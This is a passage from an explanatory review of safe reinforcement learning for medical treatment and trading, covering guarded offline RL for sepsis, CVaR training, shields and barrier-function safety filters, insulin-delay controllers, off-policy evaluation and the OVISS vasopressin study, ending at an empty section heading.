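Conservative Q-learning distrusts rare actions, but a series of common actions can still lead to a rare state. Clinicians often give a large volume of fluid in one four-hour period, for example, but seldom in ten periods running. A policy that did so would soon reach patients unlike any in its data. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore limit states as well as actions. They used 18,923 intensive care stays for sepsis, and the method has three stages:

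1. A classifier, which they call the guardian, learns a boundary around the combinations of patient condition and treatment that the records cover.
2. A simulated patient predicts what happens after each treatment by looking up similar recorded cases.
3. CPO trains a policy on the simulated patient under two kinds of constraint. One limits how often the policy goes outside the guardian's boundary. The other limits how often blood oxygen falls below 92% or urine output below 0.5 mL per kg an hour.

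CPO's temporary violations are harmless here because no real patient takes part.

The main theorem concerns a policy trained with a safety margin, meaning budgets somewhat tighter than the real ones. With probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, this policy meets the real budgets and earns close to the best reward that the covered region allows. Here β is the permitted risk of leaving that region within a set number of steps, and δ is the chance that an estimate from the data is too far off. This lower bound is 94% if β and δ are both 1%, but falls to 70% if both are 5%.

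"Safe" in this theorem means that the average cost is within budget, so an individual patient's oxygen may still fall below 92%. The proof also assumes that the probabilities in the data vary smoothly and that every combination inside the covered region is reasonably common. Yan and colleagues consider the second assumption strong but reasonable when learning from records.

The safety margin can be so large that it leaves no budget. It has to cover whatever might go wrong after the guaranteed number of steps, and the records contain only 20 four-hour steps per patient. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a guarantee for 20 steps, this part of the margin alone is about 12 times the highest cost of a single step, while the total discounted cost can never exceed 10 times that cost. A lower discount factor shrinks the margin, but the limit on leaving the covered region works as intended only if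 the discount factor is close enough to 1.

The main text also understates how much data the guardian needs. For a tolerance of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula in the main text requires 13 samples, but the proof in the appendix requires about 15,000. The sepsis records probably contain enough measurements, but the proof assumes they are independent, and many come from the same patient. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues used a faster approximation of the proof's guardian, so the theorem does not strictly cover the system they tested.

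The guardian did matter in the experiments. Adding it to the CPO policy raised agreement with clinicians from almost zero to 55% and average reward from 7.7 to 111, compared with 73.5 for the clinicians. Yan and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, also report a 78% cut in estimated mortality, from 6.32% under clinicians to 1.38%.

That last figure is much less reliable. It comes from simulated patients built the same way as those used for training, so a policy that had learned to exploit an error in the simulation could score well by exploiting it again. No real patient received the recommended treatments, and estimates of this kind can be misleading even when the simulator is accurate.

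### Training on the worst outcomes

In finance, a common way to build caution into training is to change what the system maximises. Ordinary training maximises the mean return, whereas CVaR training maximises the average of the worst returns. A distributional learner can do this directly. If it estimates 100 equally likely returns for each action, it compares actions by the average of their lowest five returns instead of all 100.

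Training a system to minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst cases, makes the worst losses as small as training can manage but doesn't guarantee that they stay below any particular level. It can also raise the mean cost. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test problem in which a system decides whether to retain or replace something. The policy with the lowest CVaR had a CVaR of 15.22, which was 1.6% below the 15.47 of the policy with the lowest mean cost, but its mean cost was 35% higher.

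*Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder version, in which each period's reward includes a penalty for the CVaR of that period's loss. Standard algorithms can handle this because the penalties add up across periods. But the method does not control the CVaR of the total loss, which also depends on whether bad periods tend to follow one another.

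*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested CVaR training on real market data. An options market maker hedges the options it trades with clients by buying or selling the underlying asset. An option's *delta* is the change in its value when the underlying asset's price rises by 1. If the market maker's options have a total delta of −50, buying 50 shares cancels the effect of small price moves. Traders call this delta hedging. The learned policy could hedge more or less than this amount each day.

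The researchers trained the policy on S&P 500 prices and option quotes from 1996 to 2017, and tested it on data from January 2018 to August 2023. Each episode lasted 40 trading days, client orders arrived at random, and every hedging trade incurred a 0.03% charge. They compared the policy with delta hedging, six simpler rules chosen using the training data, and versions of the same system trained in artificial markets.

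Averaged over five training runs, the CVaR was −77.7 for the learned policy and −80.2 for delta hedging, a 3.1% reduction in the worst losses. The policy also beat the six rules. A version trained on a simple simulated market, with constant volatility and no crashes, did not beat delta hedging, and versions trained on more realistic artificial markets recovered only part of the gain. This suggests that training on real crashes changed what the system learned.

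The policy largely learned to bet on falling markets. When the options had a negative delta, it bought fewer shares than delta hedging required, especially after prices had already dropped, so the desk stood to gain from further falls. The reduction reached 8.9% in volatile, falling markets, but in rising markets the policy did 7% to 10% worse than delta hedging. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from a single stretch of history. That stretch contains only about 36 separate periods of 40 trading days, so the worst 5% is about two periods.

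## Can a separate check on each action guarantee safety?

A policy that meets its limits on average can still propose a dangerous dose or order. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action before it reaches the pump or exchange, and blocks or changes it if necessary.

A filter's guarantee depends on what it limits. It can enforce a cap on the dose directly, but to keep glucose above a floor, it has to predict how the dose will affect glucose, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is.

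### Fixed caps

The simplest filter is a fixed cap, which needs no model of the patient or the market. Examples include a maximum dose and most of the pre-trade limits that brokers must apply by law.

*MARS* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) applies fixed rules to the output of a learned portfolio manager. Ten reinforcement learning agents with different risk tolerances propose trades, and another network combines the proposals. The rules then adjust the combined proposal so that no stock exceeds 20% of the portfolio, some cash stays in reserve, and the system never sells shares it doesn't own.

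In a test on 50 Hong Kong stocks in 2022, the MARS portfolio still fell 32.7% from its peak, compared with 41.1% for the Hang Seng index. Rules like these can't prevent such a fall. A portfolio of five stocks, each just under the 20% cap, obeys all of them, but if all five stocks lose a third of their value, the portfolio loses almost a third too. The researchers tested MARS without some of its other parts, but never without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped.

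### Shields

A *shield* also takes account of what could happen after the action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed an early version for reinforcement learning, which corrects an action only if it would violate a written safety specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute a shield from a model of the environment:

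1. Mark every state that violates the specification, such as glucose below the floor.
2. Mark every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked state, whatever the system does.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no more states to mark.

The shield then permits an action only if it cannot lead to a marked state. The shield can either give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it.

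In one of their simulations, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone might try to hit it. The shielded learner never had a collision, even during training, and learned much faster than an unshielded one. But the drones moved on a small grid. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states. GLUCOSE's 70 features would give more than a billion trillion combinations even if each could only be high or low. A designer can leave out features that don't affect safety, but in intensive care it is hard to know which ones those are.

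Planning for the worst case can rule out every treatment, because almost any dose could harm some patient. A *probabilistic shield* instead permits an action if the risk of harm over a set number of steps would stay below a threshold, assuming the system makes the safest possible choices afterwards.

Under that assumption, the shield can permit a total risk above the threshold. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk over four steps, and at each step the policy can choose either a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the policy could choose harmless ones from then on. It permits the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A policy that takes the risky action all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Counting the risks already taken would solve it, but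 they say such methods tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function*, h, measures how much margin remains before a limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. The filter requires that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(current state)

where κ is the largest share of the margin that the system may use in one step.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 6.0 mmol/L and the floor is 3.9 (about 70 mg/dL), which leaves a margin of 2.1. If κ is 20%, glucose may fall by at most 20% of that margin, or 0.42, in one step, so the predicted next value must be at least 5.58. The policy proposes two units of insulin, and the model predicts that each unit will lower glucose by 0.5, which would bring it to 5.0. The filter therefore reduces the dose to 0.84 units. If the policy keeps proposing too much, the permitted fall shrinks as glucose approaches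 the floor, and the lowest values permitted over the three steps after 5.58 are 5.24, 4.98 and 4.76.

A filter that checked only the floor would have allowed 4.2 units. If the patient were twice as sensitive to insulin as the model assumed, that dose would lower glucose to 1.8, which is dangerously low. The 0.84 units would lower it to 5.16, and the filter could correct for the error after the next reading.

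### Tail-Safe

Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, uses barrier functions to control a policy that hedges with instruments linked to the S&P 500 and to the VIX, an index of how volatile traders expect the S&P 500 to be. Training aims to reduce the policy's CVaR. At each step, the policy proposes a set of trades u₀, and the filter looks for the trades u that

minimise ½(u − u₀)ᵀH(u − u₀) + cᵀu + ρΣζᵢ

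subject to hᵢ(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − κᵢΔt) hᵢ(current state) − ζᵢ for every barrier i

The first term penalises departures from the proposal, and H weights each kind of departure. The second term is the cost of trading, and Δt is the length of a step. The *slack* variables ζᵢ let the filter relax a barrier it can't satisfy, at a large penalty ρ.

The barriers can cover leverage, liquidity, short positions and drawdown. If leverage is 2.5, the cap is 3 and the filter may use 20% of the margin per step, for example, the predicted leverage after the trade can be at most 2.6. The trades must also meet three requirements that have no slack:

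- The portfolio's exposure to prices and volatility must stay close to a target.
- Each trade must stay within size limits and can't differ too much from the previous one.
- The direction of the trades must agree with a set of signals, such as estimates of which trades would reduce losses.

When the filter needs no slack, it makes the smallest change that satisfies all the limits, after allowing for trading costs. It also records which limit forced the change, so a risk manager can see why the system changed a trade.

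The main safety theorem allows for errors in the model. Suppose the real next state is never further than w from the predicted one, and h changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If the filter adds a margin ε of at least Lw to each barrier, then

h(real next state) ≥ h(predicted next state) − Lw ≥ (1 − κΔt) h(current state) + ε − Lw ≥ 0

A portfolio that starts within its limits therefore stays within them if κΔt is at most 1. The optimisation above does not include ε, so a designer has to add this margin for the theorem to apply. Without it, zero slack guarantees only that the *predicted* state is safe.

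Zhang tested the system in a simulated market. The simulation generates share prices and calculates the VIX from the same set of option prices, which allow no risk-free profit. It sends orders to a simulated order book, where trades move the price. The stress tests varied the volatility, the correlation between share prices and volatility, the size of the market impact, and the time left before the options expired.

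Tail-Safe had smaller losses in the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes than a baseline that used the optimisation alone, and similar results in the middle of the range. Zhang reports this in charts and a table of arrows but gives no numbers for the losses, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. A version trained on average losses stayed within the hard limits but had larger extreme losses, which suggests that a filter can't replace risk-averse training.

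Zhang also reports no violations of the hard limits when the filter needed no slack, which is close to true by definition. The rate at which the filter did need slack would be more useful, but Zhang says only that this was rare.

The paper also acknowledges that it used no real market data, simplified how orders are filled, and did not simulate traders trying to exploit the system. The barriers rely on local approximations, and there is no guarantee when the filter needs slack. A companion paper, *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging*, makes the weaker claim that a similar controller stays within its limits "with high probability" under random shocks.

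### Errors beyond the bound

The theorem assumes a bound on the model's error that always holds. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees also always depend on the model. If a model of insulin leaves out kidney function, a shield computed from it can't protect patients who clear insulin slowly. Measurements can be wrong too. If a sensor reads 6.0 mmol/L when the patient's glucose is 4.2, the approved 0.84 units would lower it to 3.78, below the floor.

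In markets, it is hard to set a bound that price moves are sure to stay within. Suppose a fund with a leverage cap of 3 holds $250 million of shares, $150 million of them bought with borrowed money. Its leverage is 250/100, or 2.5. If prices fall by 10% before the fund can trade, it has $225 million of shares and $75 million of its own money, so its leverage rises to 3. A larger fall breaks the cap before the filter has another order to check. The designer could assume a larger fall and hold leverage lower from the start, but the fund would then earn somewhat less in every ordinary month.

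### Insulin that is already in the body

Insulin's effect builds up slowly and lasts for hours, but the glucose example assumed that it acts within one step. Suppose only a tenth of the effect arrives in the first step, so each unit lowers glucose by 0.05 mmol/L at first and by 0.5 in total. The one-step filter would then approve 8.4 units, because the predicted fall is still only 0.42. Unless the patient ate something, glucose would eventually drop by 4.2, to 1.8, even if the pump delivered nothing more.

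Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, design a controller around this delay. It comes from control theory and doesn't learn, but it shows what a guarantee for insulin requires. Their model has three layers:

dI/dt = −n(I + I_b) + u/V

dX/dt = −P₂X + P₃I

dG/dt = −S_G G − X(G + G_b) + D

The pump rate u raises blood insulin, I, which gradually raises X, the strength of insulin's effect on glucose. X lowers blood glucose, G. I and G are differences from the patient's baseline levels, I_b and G_b. D is glucose from meals, V is the volume in which the insulin spreads, and the other symbols are rates that vary between patients.

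The pump rate appears only in the first equation, so when Singh and colleagues divide time into steps, a dose changes I after one step, X after two and glucose after three. A filter that looked only one step ahead in this model would allow any dose the pump could deliver, because the predicted effect on the next glucose reading would be zero. The model adds insulin directly to the blood, but a home pump delivers it under the skin, which makes the real delay even longer.

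Their controller works backwards through the layers. It calculates how strong insulin's effect should be, then how much insulin must be in the blood to produce that effect, and finally how fast the pump should run. They prove that glucose stays within a chosen range if six inequalities hold. These require, for example, that the pump can deliver enough insulin for the largest meal, and that the body clears insulin quickly enough when the pump stops.

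At the lower glucose limit, the guarantee holds only if the insulin still acting lowers glucose more slowly than the body raises it, because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. With the model's average values, a patient with a baseline of 110 mg/dL who has fallen to 70 would recover by about 1.1 mg/dL a minute without insulin.

The proof also assumes known bounds on meals, on the patient's characteristics and on the error in estimating I and X, which no home sensor measures. Singh and colleagues set the error bound at three standard deviations and treat it as certain. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% would exceed that bound, or nearly one a day with a reading every five minutes. The disturbance term D can only raise glucose, so the proof covers exercise only if the assumed ranges for the patient's characteristics are wide enough to include its effects.

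### When no action is safe

The shield method fails if no safe action exists, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements where possible. If the system enters a dangerous state anyway, it needs a fallback, such as landing a drone, but medicine and finance often have no equivalent.

If glucose has already fallen to 3.4 mmol/L, the barrier condition requires the next value to be at least 3.5, but a pump that delivers only insulin can't raise glucose. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) points out that such a pump can do no more than switch off after an excessive dose. Staying off is dangerous too, because people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive. A controller for vasopressors has even fewer safe options, because stopping the drug suddenly can cause a patient's blood pressure to collapse.

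Blocking every order would have contained much of the damage at Knight Capital, but it can be the wrong response for a desk that is hedging. Suppose the desk's options have a delta of −50 and it holds 50 shares to offset them. The price falls, and the delta becomes −20. If the filter blocks all trading, the desk still holds 50 shares and is exposed to further falls as if it held 30 unhedged shares. Another fall of $10 a share would cost it about $300, plus more as the delta kept changing.

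Tail-Safe's requirement on trade direction can rule out doing nothing. Zhang recommends a small positive threshold for how strongly a trade must agree with the signals. A trade of zero doesn't agree with any signal, so it fails. If two signals point in opposite directions, every trade fails. Slack doesn't help because it applies only to the barriers. The companion paper has a more sensible default of trading only when the expected reduction in risk is large enough compared with the cost.

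Limits can also conflict. After a sharp fall, a fund might have to sell 1,000 contracts to get back under its leverage cap while another rule allows only 200 at a time. The firm should decide in advance which rule takes priority. Otherwise, the choice depends on whichever penalties someone happened to put in the software.

### Longer look-ahead, wider margins and a fallback

A filter can account for delayed effects by checking the whole predicted path, but forecasts become less accurate further ahead. In the example with slow insulin, the patient has 2.1 mmol/L of margin and each unit eventually lowers glucose by 0.5 mmol/L, so with an exact forecast the filter could allow at most 4.2 units, including insulin still acting from earlier doses. If the forecast could be wrong by 1.0 mmol/L by the time the insulin has finished working, the limit falls to 2.2 units. If it could be wrong by more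 than 2.1 mmol/L, the filter would allow no insulin.

Designers can estimate the size of that error from data. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) presents TSODE, a learned insulin controller that forecasts a range of glucose values and checks each dose with a *conformal* method. Conformal methods set the width of the range from past forecast errors instead of a guess about the largest error, for example making it wide enough to contain the true value 95% of the time. However, the 95% is an average over cases like those in the data, so the range could miss the true value much more often after exercise or during an infection.

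Wider margins protect against errors but weaken treatment. Suppose that in the first example, where insulin acts at once, the forecast for the next step could be wrong by 0.3.

| Current glucose | Largest dose, no error margin | Largest dose, error margin of 0.3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0 mmol/L | 4.44 units | 3.84 units | 14% |
| 6.0 mmol/L | 0.84 units | 0.24 units | 71% |

The error margin has little effect on the dose when glucose is high and the patient needs insulin most. Near the floor, it removes most of the dose, which is usually acceptable. But with an error margin of 0.5, a patient now at 6.0 would need a predicted next value of at least 6.08. If the model predicts that glucose will stay at 6.0 without insulin, even a zero dose fails the check. The designer would then have to let glucose fall by more than 20% of its distance to the floor per step, which makes the approach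 to the floor less gradual.

The drone experiments also show that extra caution can reduce performance. In a second task, with wind that could blow the drone into buildings, Könighofer and colleagues tried risk thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps. The 0% shield sent the drone on a long detour and lowered its final reward. With the 3% and 5% shields, the drone learned faster and got more reward than with the 0% shield or no shield, but it crashed more often than with the 0% shield. A few crashes are acceptable in a simulation, but a hospital couldn't choose its threshold this way.

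One way to handle the lack of a safe default action is to use a fallback controller. *Neural Simplex Architecture* pairs a neural network with a simpler baseline controller. For insulin dosing, it defines a state as *recoverable* if the baseline controller could take over from there without letting glucose fall more than 3.8 mmol/L below a target of 7.8 mmol/L. The system has to switch to the baseline controller while the state is still recoverable, because switching after an excessive dose would be too late. It returns control to the network only if it predicts that it won't need to switch again for a set time.

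The network can also learn from these interventions. In 1,000 simulated runs where the original network always reached an unrecoverable state, a retrained version never did. The simulation used a linear model of the patient, though, and the result may not hold for a real patient if that model is inaccurate.

Every switch to a fallback gives up whatever advantage the learned policy had. An options desk may give up little, since the policy trained on real S&P 500 data was only slightly better at limiting the worst losses than ordinary delta hedging, a natural fallback. A hospital could fall back on its existing insulin protocol, but someone would need to test the handover as well as the protocol. The protocol would take over in the cases that the learned policy had handled worst, often with several units of the policy's insulin still acting.

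## What can hospital records show about a new treatment policy?

Caps and fallback protocols limit the harm a learned policy can do, but a hospital also needs to know whether patients would do better under the policy than under current care. Before a trial, most of the evidence comes from records of how clinicians treated earlier patients. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy.

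### Reweighting the patients who match

Hospital records can show how past patients fared when their treatment happened to agree with the new policy, but these patients may not be typical. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 patients in shock, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. Clinicians gave a certain drug mostly to the severely ill patients, and the new policy would give it to everyone.

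| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Given the drug | 20 | 80 |
| Survivors among those given the drug | 18 (90%) | 48 (60%) |
| Weight of each patient given the drug | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 |

Of the 100 patients who got the drug, 66 survived. That rate is too low an estimate for the new policy, which gives everyone the drug, because 80% of the patients who got it were severely ill, compared with half of all 200 patients. *Importance sampling* corrects this by weighting each patient by the probability of their treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy. Among patients who got the drug, the 48 severely ill survivors each get a weight of 1.25, and the other 18 survivors each get a weight of 5. The estimated survival rate becomes (5 × 18 + 1.25 × 48)/200, or 75%, which is the average of the survival rates for less severely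 ill patients (90%) and severely ill patients (60%) who got the drug.

When treatment involves a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and the product covers all of patient i's decisions. If Gᵢ is the patient's return, the ordinary estimate for n patients is ΣwᵢGᵢ/n. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead:

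V = Σwᵢ Gᵢ / Σwᵢ

This version is steadier, because a very large weight can't push the estimate outside the range of returns that patients had, but it is biased when few patients match. If only one does, the estimate is that patient's return.

Researchers also have to estimate the behaviour policy with another model, and small errors in that model multiply too. If the model understates the probability of the recorded treatment by 5% at each of 18 decisions for one group of patients, that group's weights will be 2.5 times too large.

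### How the records run out

If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, a patient gets a weight of zero if the clinicians depart from it even once. If clinicians match the policy 80% of the time over 18 decisions, the share of patients whose treatment matches throughout is 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, which leaves about 180 patients out of 10,000. If they match it only half the time, a million patients would leave about four.

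The patients who remain also tend to be the straightforward cases. Suppose clinicians match the policy 90% of the time for straightforward cases and 60% of the time for difficult ones, and each group makes up half of the 10,000 patients. About 750 straightforward patients would match throughout, but the expected number of difficult patients is only 0.5. Most likely there would be none, and the estimate would then describe only straightforward patients. A confidence interval calculated from those patients wouldn't account for the missing difficult cases.

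If one difficult patient does match, that patient gets a weight of about 9,800, compared with 6.7 for each of the others. Two thirds of the estimate then depends on whether this one patient lived or died. Statisticians measure the imbalance with the *effective sample size*, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is 2.3 here even though 751 patients matched.

Researchers often cap the weights to prevent such swings. A cap of 100 would reduce the difficult patient's share of the estimate from two thirds to 2%. The estimate would be much more stable, but it would barely reflect the difficult half of the hospital's patients.

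### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't need patients who match the policy from start to finish. It trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the return to expect if the patient receives treatment a now and the new policy makes every later decision. The training target for each recorded step is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the treatment the new policy would choose in the next state. Q-learning uses the highest estimate among all the treatments at this point, because it is looking for a better policy. Fitted Q-evaluation only wants to know how good a given policy is. The researchers calculate the targets with the current network, retrain it to match them, and repeat. They then average its estimates over the patients' starting states.

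Suppose a patient gets fluids at 8:00 and still has low blood pressure at noon. The new policy would start a vasopressor, but the patient's doctor waited. Importance sampling discards this patient's record. Fitted Q-evaluation still uses the morning's decision and estimates what would have happened after noon from other patients in a similar condition whose doctors did start the drug.

If no doctor ever started the drug for a patient in that condition, the network still produces an estimate, but only by extrapolating. The method also assumes that patients with similar recorded states really are similar.

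*Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches by using importance weights to correct the network's errors. They give the right answer on average if either the weights or the network is correct, but a gap in the records can make both wrong. *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) criticizes the lack of a standard way to choose among these methods. The choice can determine how a policy ranks, as it did for Fang and colleagues' cautious vasopressor policy, which came first by one estimate and last by another.

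### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician in 2018, and it remains the best-known attempt to learn treatment from intensive care records. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the setup. The records covered adults with sepsis from 24 hours before its onset to 48 hours after, divided into at most 18 four-hour steps. Komorowski's team grouped fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gave 25 possible treatments at every step. They also sorted the patients' conditions into a limited set of states. The system then learned which treatments tended to lead to survival at 90 days.

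The team evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling and concluded that its treatments were better on average than the clinicians'. With 18 steps and 25 treatments to choose from, such an estimate can easily depend on a few patients.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the system in 2019 after examining its recommendations for individual patients. An average score can hide recommendations that a doctor would reject at once. For example, Festor and colleagues later checked the original system's safety and found it nearly as likely as clinicians to make an unsafe decision.

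Later researchers mostly kept the same data, time steps and treatment levels, although many replaced the fixed set of states with continuous measurements. The many sepsis papers with good results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they share a dataset and any faults in it.

### Reasons that the record leaves out

In the example of 200 patients in shock, importance sampling worked because the record showed who was severely ill. If the record had not shown this, each of the 100 patients who got the drug would have had a weight of 2, because clinicians gave it to half of all patients. The estimate would then have been 2 × 66/200, or 66%, instead of 75%.

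The comparison with untreated patients would be more misleading. If the drug has no effect, 72 of the 80 untreated mild patients and 12 of the 20 untreated severe patients survive, for a total of 84 out of 100. The drug then appears to cut survival from 84% to 66%, because doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. This is *confounding*, the distortion that occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the treatment and the outcome. More records of the same kind would make the wrong answer more precise, and fitted Q-evaluation would produce the same error.

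A missing measurement can carry information because whether staff record something depends on the patient's hidden condition, as Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) observe in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because the patient looks worse. Researchers often fill gaps by carrying the last value forward, so a patient whose lactate was normal ten hours ago still appears to have normal lactate. A learning algorithm could also treat the test itself as a sign of danger, but that would stop working in a hospital that tested everyone every four hours.

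Decisions to stop treatment near death cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 patients have very low blood pressure and receive no vasopressor. For 50 of them, the family and doctors have agreed to stop treatment, and all 50 die. The other 50 are well enough to manage without the drug, and 45 survive. Survival without a vasopressor is therefore 45% overall, but 90% among patients whom the doctors were still trying to save. A learner that could not tell the two groups apart would rate withholding the drug as very dangerous.

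Sepsis studies therefore usually exclude palliative patients, but researchers have to base the exclusion on what doctors knew when they made each decision. If researchers remove everyone who ended up in palliative care, they also remove patients who moved there after treatment failed, which makes the treatment look better than it was.

Researchers can partly check the reweighting by measuring *covariate balance*, which is how closely the reweighted patients resemble the full group in age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* applies such a check to sepsis. Poor balance is a clear warning, but the check cannot detect differences in characteristics that nobody recorded.

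### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually give norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may add a second one, vasopressin, if that isn't enough, but it is unclear when they should add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues tried to learn the best time from data on 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals.

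The researchers trained the policy on the records of 3,608 patients in California. It recommended whether to start vasopressin every hour for up to 120 hours. They tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from hospitals elsewhere. Among the larger group, the policy's recommendations differed greatly from what clinicians did.

| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
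| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point | 0.37 µg per kg a minute | 0.20 µg per kg a minute |
| Median organ failure score, from 0 to 24 | 9 | 7 |

When treatment in a given hour matched the policy, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The adjustment gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition, much as importance sampling does. Outcomes estimated with weighted importance sampling were also better under the policy than under the clinicians' treatment.

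The odds ratio compares cases where clinicians agreed with the policy to cases where they disagreed, so it doesn't measure the effect of vasopressin itself. Clinicians also rarely matched the policy's exact timing. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and who received it at some point, only 338 started it in the hour the policy recommended.

Kalimouttou and colleagues took confounding seriously and ran several checks. One was the *E-value*, the strength that a hidden factor would need in order to explain away the whole result. If R is the risk ratio, turned upside down when it is below 1, the formula is

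E = R + √(R(R − 1))

Deaths were common, so the usual approximation for the risk ratio is the square root of the odds ratio, here 0.9. R is then 1.11 and E is 1.46, as the paper reports. A hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of treatment that agreed with the policy and the risk of death by 46%, beyond what the recorded variables explained. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

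The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review for intensive care doctors, lists other omissions: heart ultrasound, response to fluids, changes within the hour, and how quickly colour returns to the skin after a doctor presses it.

The researchers also checked whether agreement with the policy was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hour, which no drug should affect. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. They reasonably report no association, but the interval is too wide to rule out a distortion as large as their main result.

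They also tested a rule that should show no benefit, giving everyone vasopressin two hours after shock began, and it showed none (odds ratio 1.10). But this rule isn't very different from the policy, which gives the drug to 87% of patients after a median of four hours. If the policy's advantage is real, it must depend heavily on picking the right patients and the right hour.

The result also depended on technical choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the interval included 1. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. Adding features of the hospital and intensive care unit to the analysis of the largest outside dataset gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

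The case for the policy is still respectable. The association was consistent across the outside datasets. Vasopressin also has a plausible mechanism, since the body's own supply can run short in septic shock and replacing it reduces the norepinephrine a patient needs. In VASST, a randomized trial of 778 patients, vasopressin did not reduce deaths overall. Among the less severely ill, however, 26.5% of those given it died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of the others, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. This subgroup result is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the learned policy.

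Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the clinicians with three simple rules, all of which did worse. This is weak evidence that a learned policy is necessary, because all three rules start vasopressin only once the patient is very ill. One starts it only when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. A rule that started it at 0.2 would have been a much fairer comparison.

The Bottom Line also questions the reward. The policy earned one point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 points for a death, with smaller bonuses for improving test results. Without those bonuses, the policy earns 24 points for a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours, the same as for a patient who dies after 44 hours. The training method also had no penalty for untried actions, unlike the conservative Q-learning used in GLUCOSE.

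*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, finds the benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest and advises caution. It cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a 5% lower risk of death, with an uncertainty interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. The kidney results are even harder to reconcile with the trials. In OVISS, patients whose care matched the policy had less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment, whereas The Bottom Line reports that trials found little improvement in kidney function. Such a large difference suggests that these patients were healthier in ways not captured in the data.

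Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. They acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects, and that patients given vasopressin early may have done better partly because staff watched them more closely.

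One trial should at least settle whether earlier vasopressin helps. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between two strategies. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg a minute, and under the other they wait until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If fewer patients die with the lower threshold, OVISS will have been right to favor earlier vasopressin, but hospitals could then adopt that threshold without any learned policy.

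### Putting readings and doses in order

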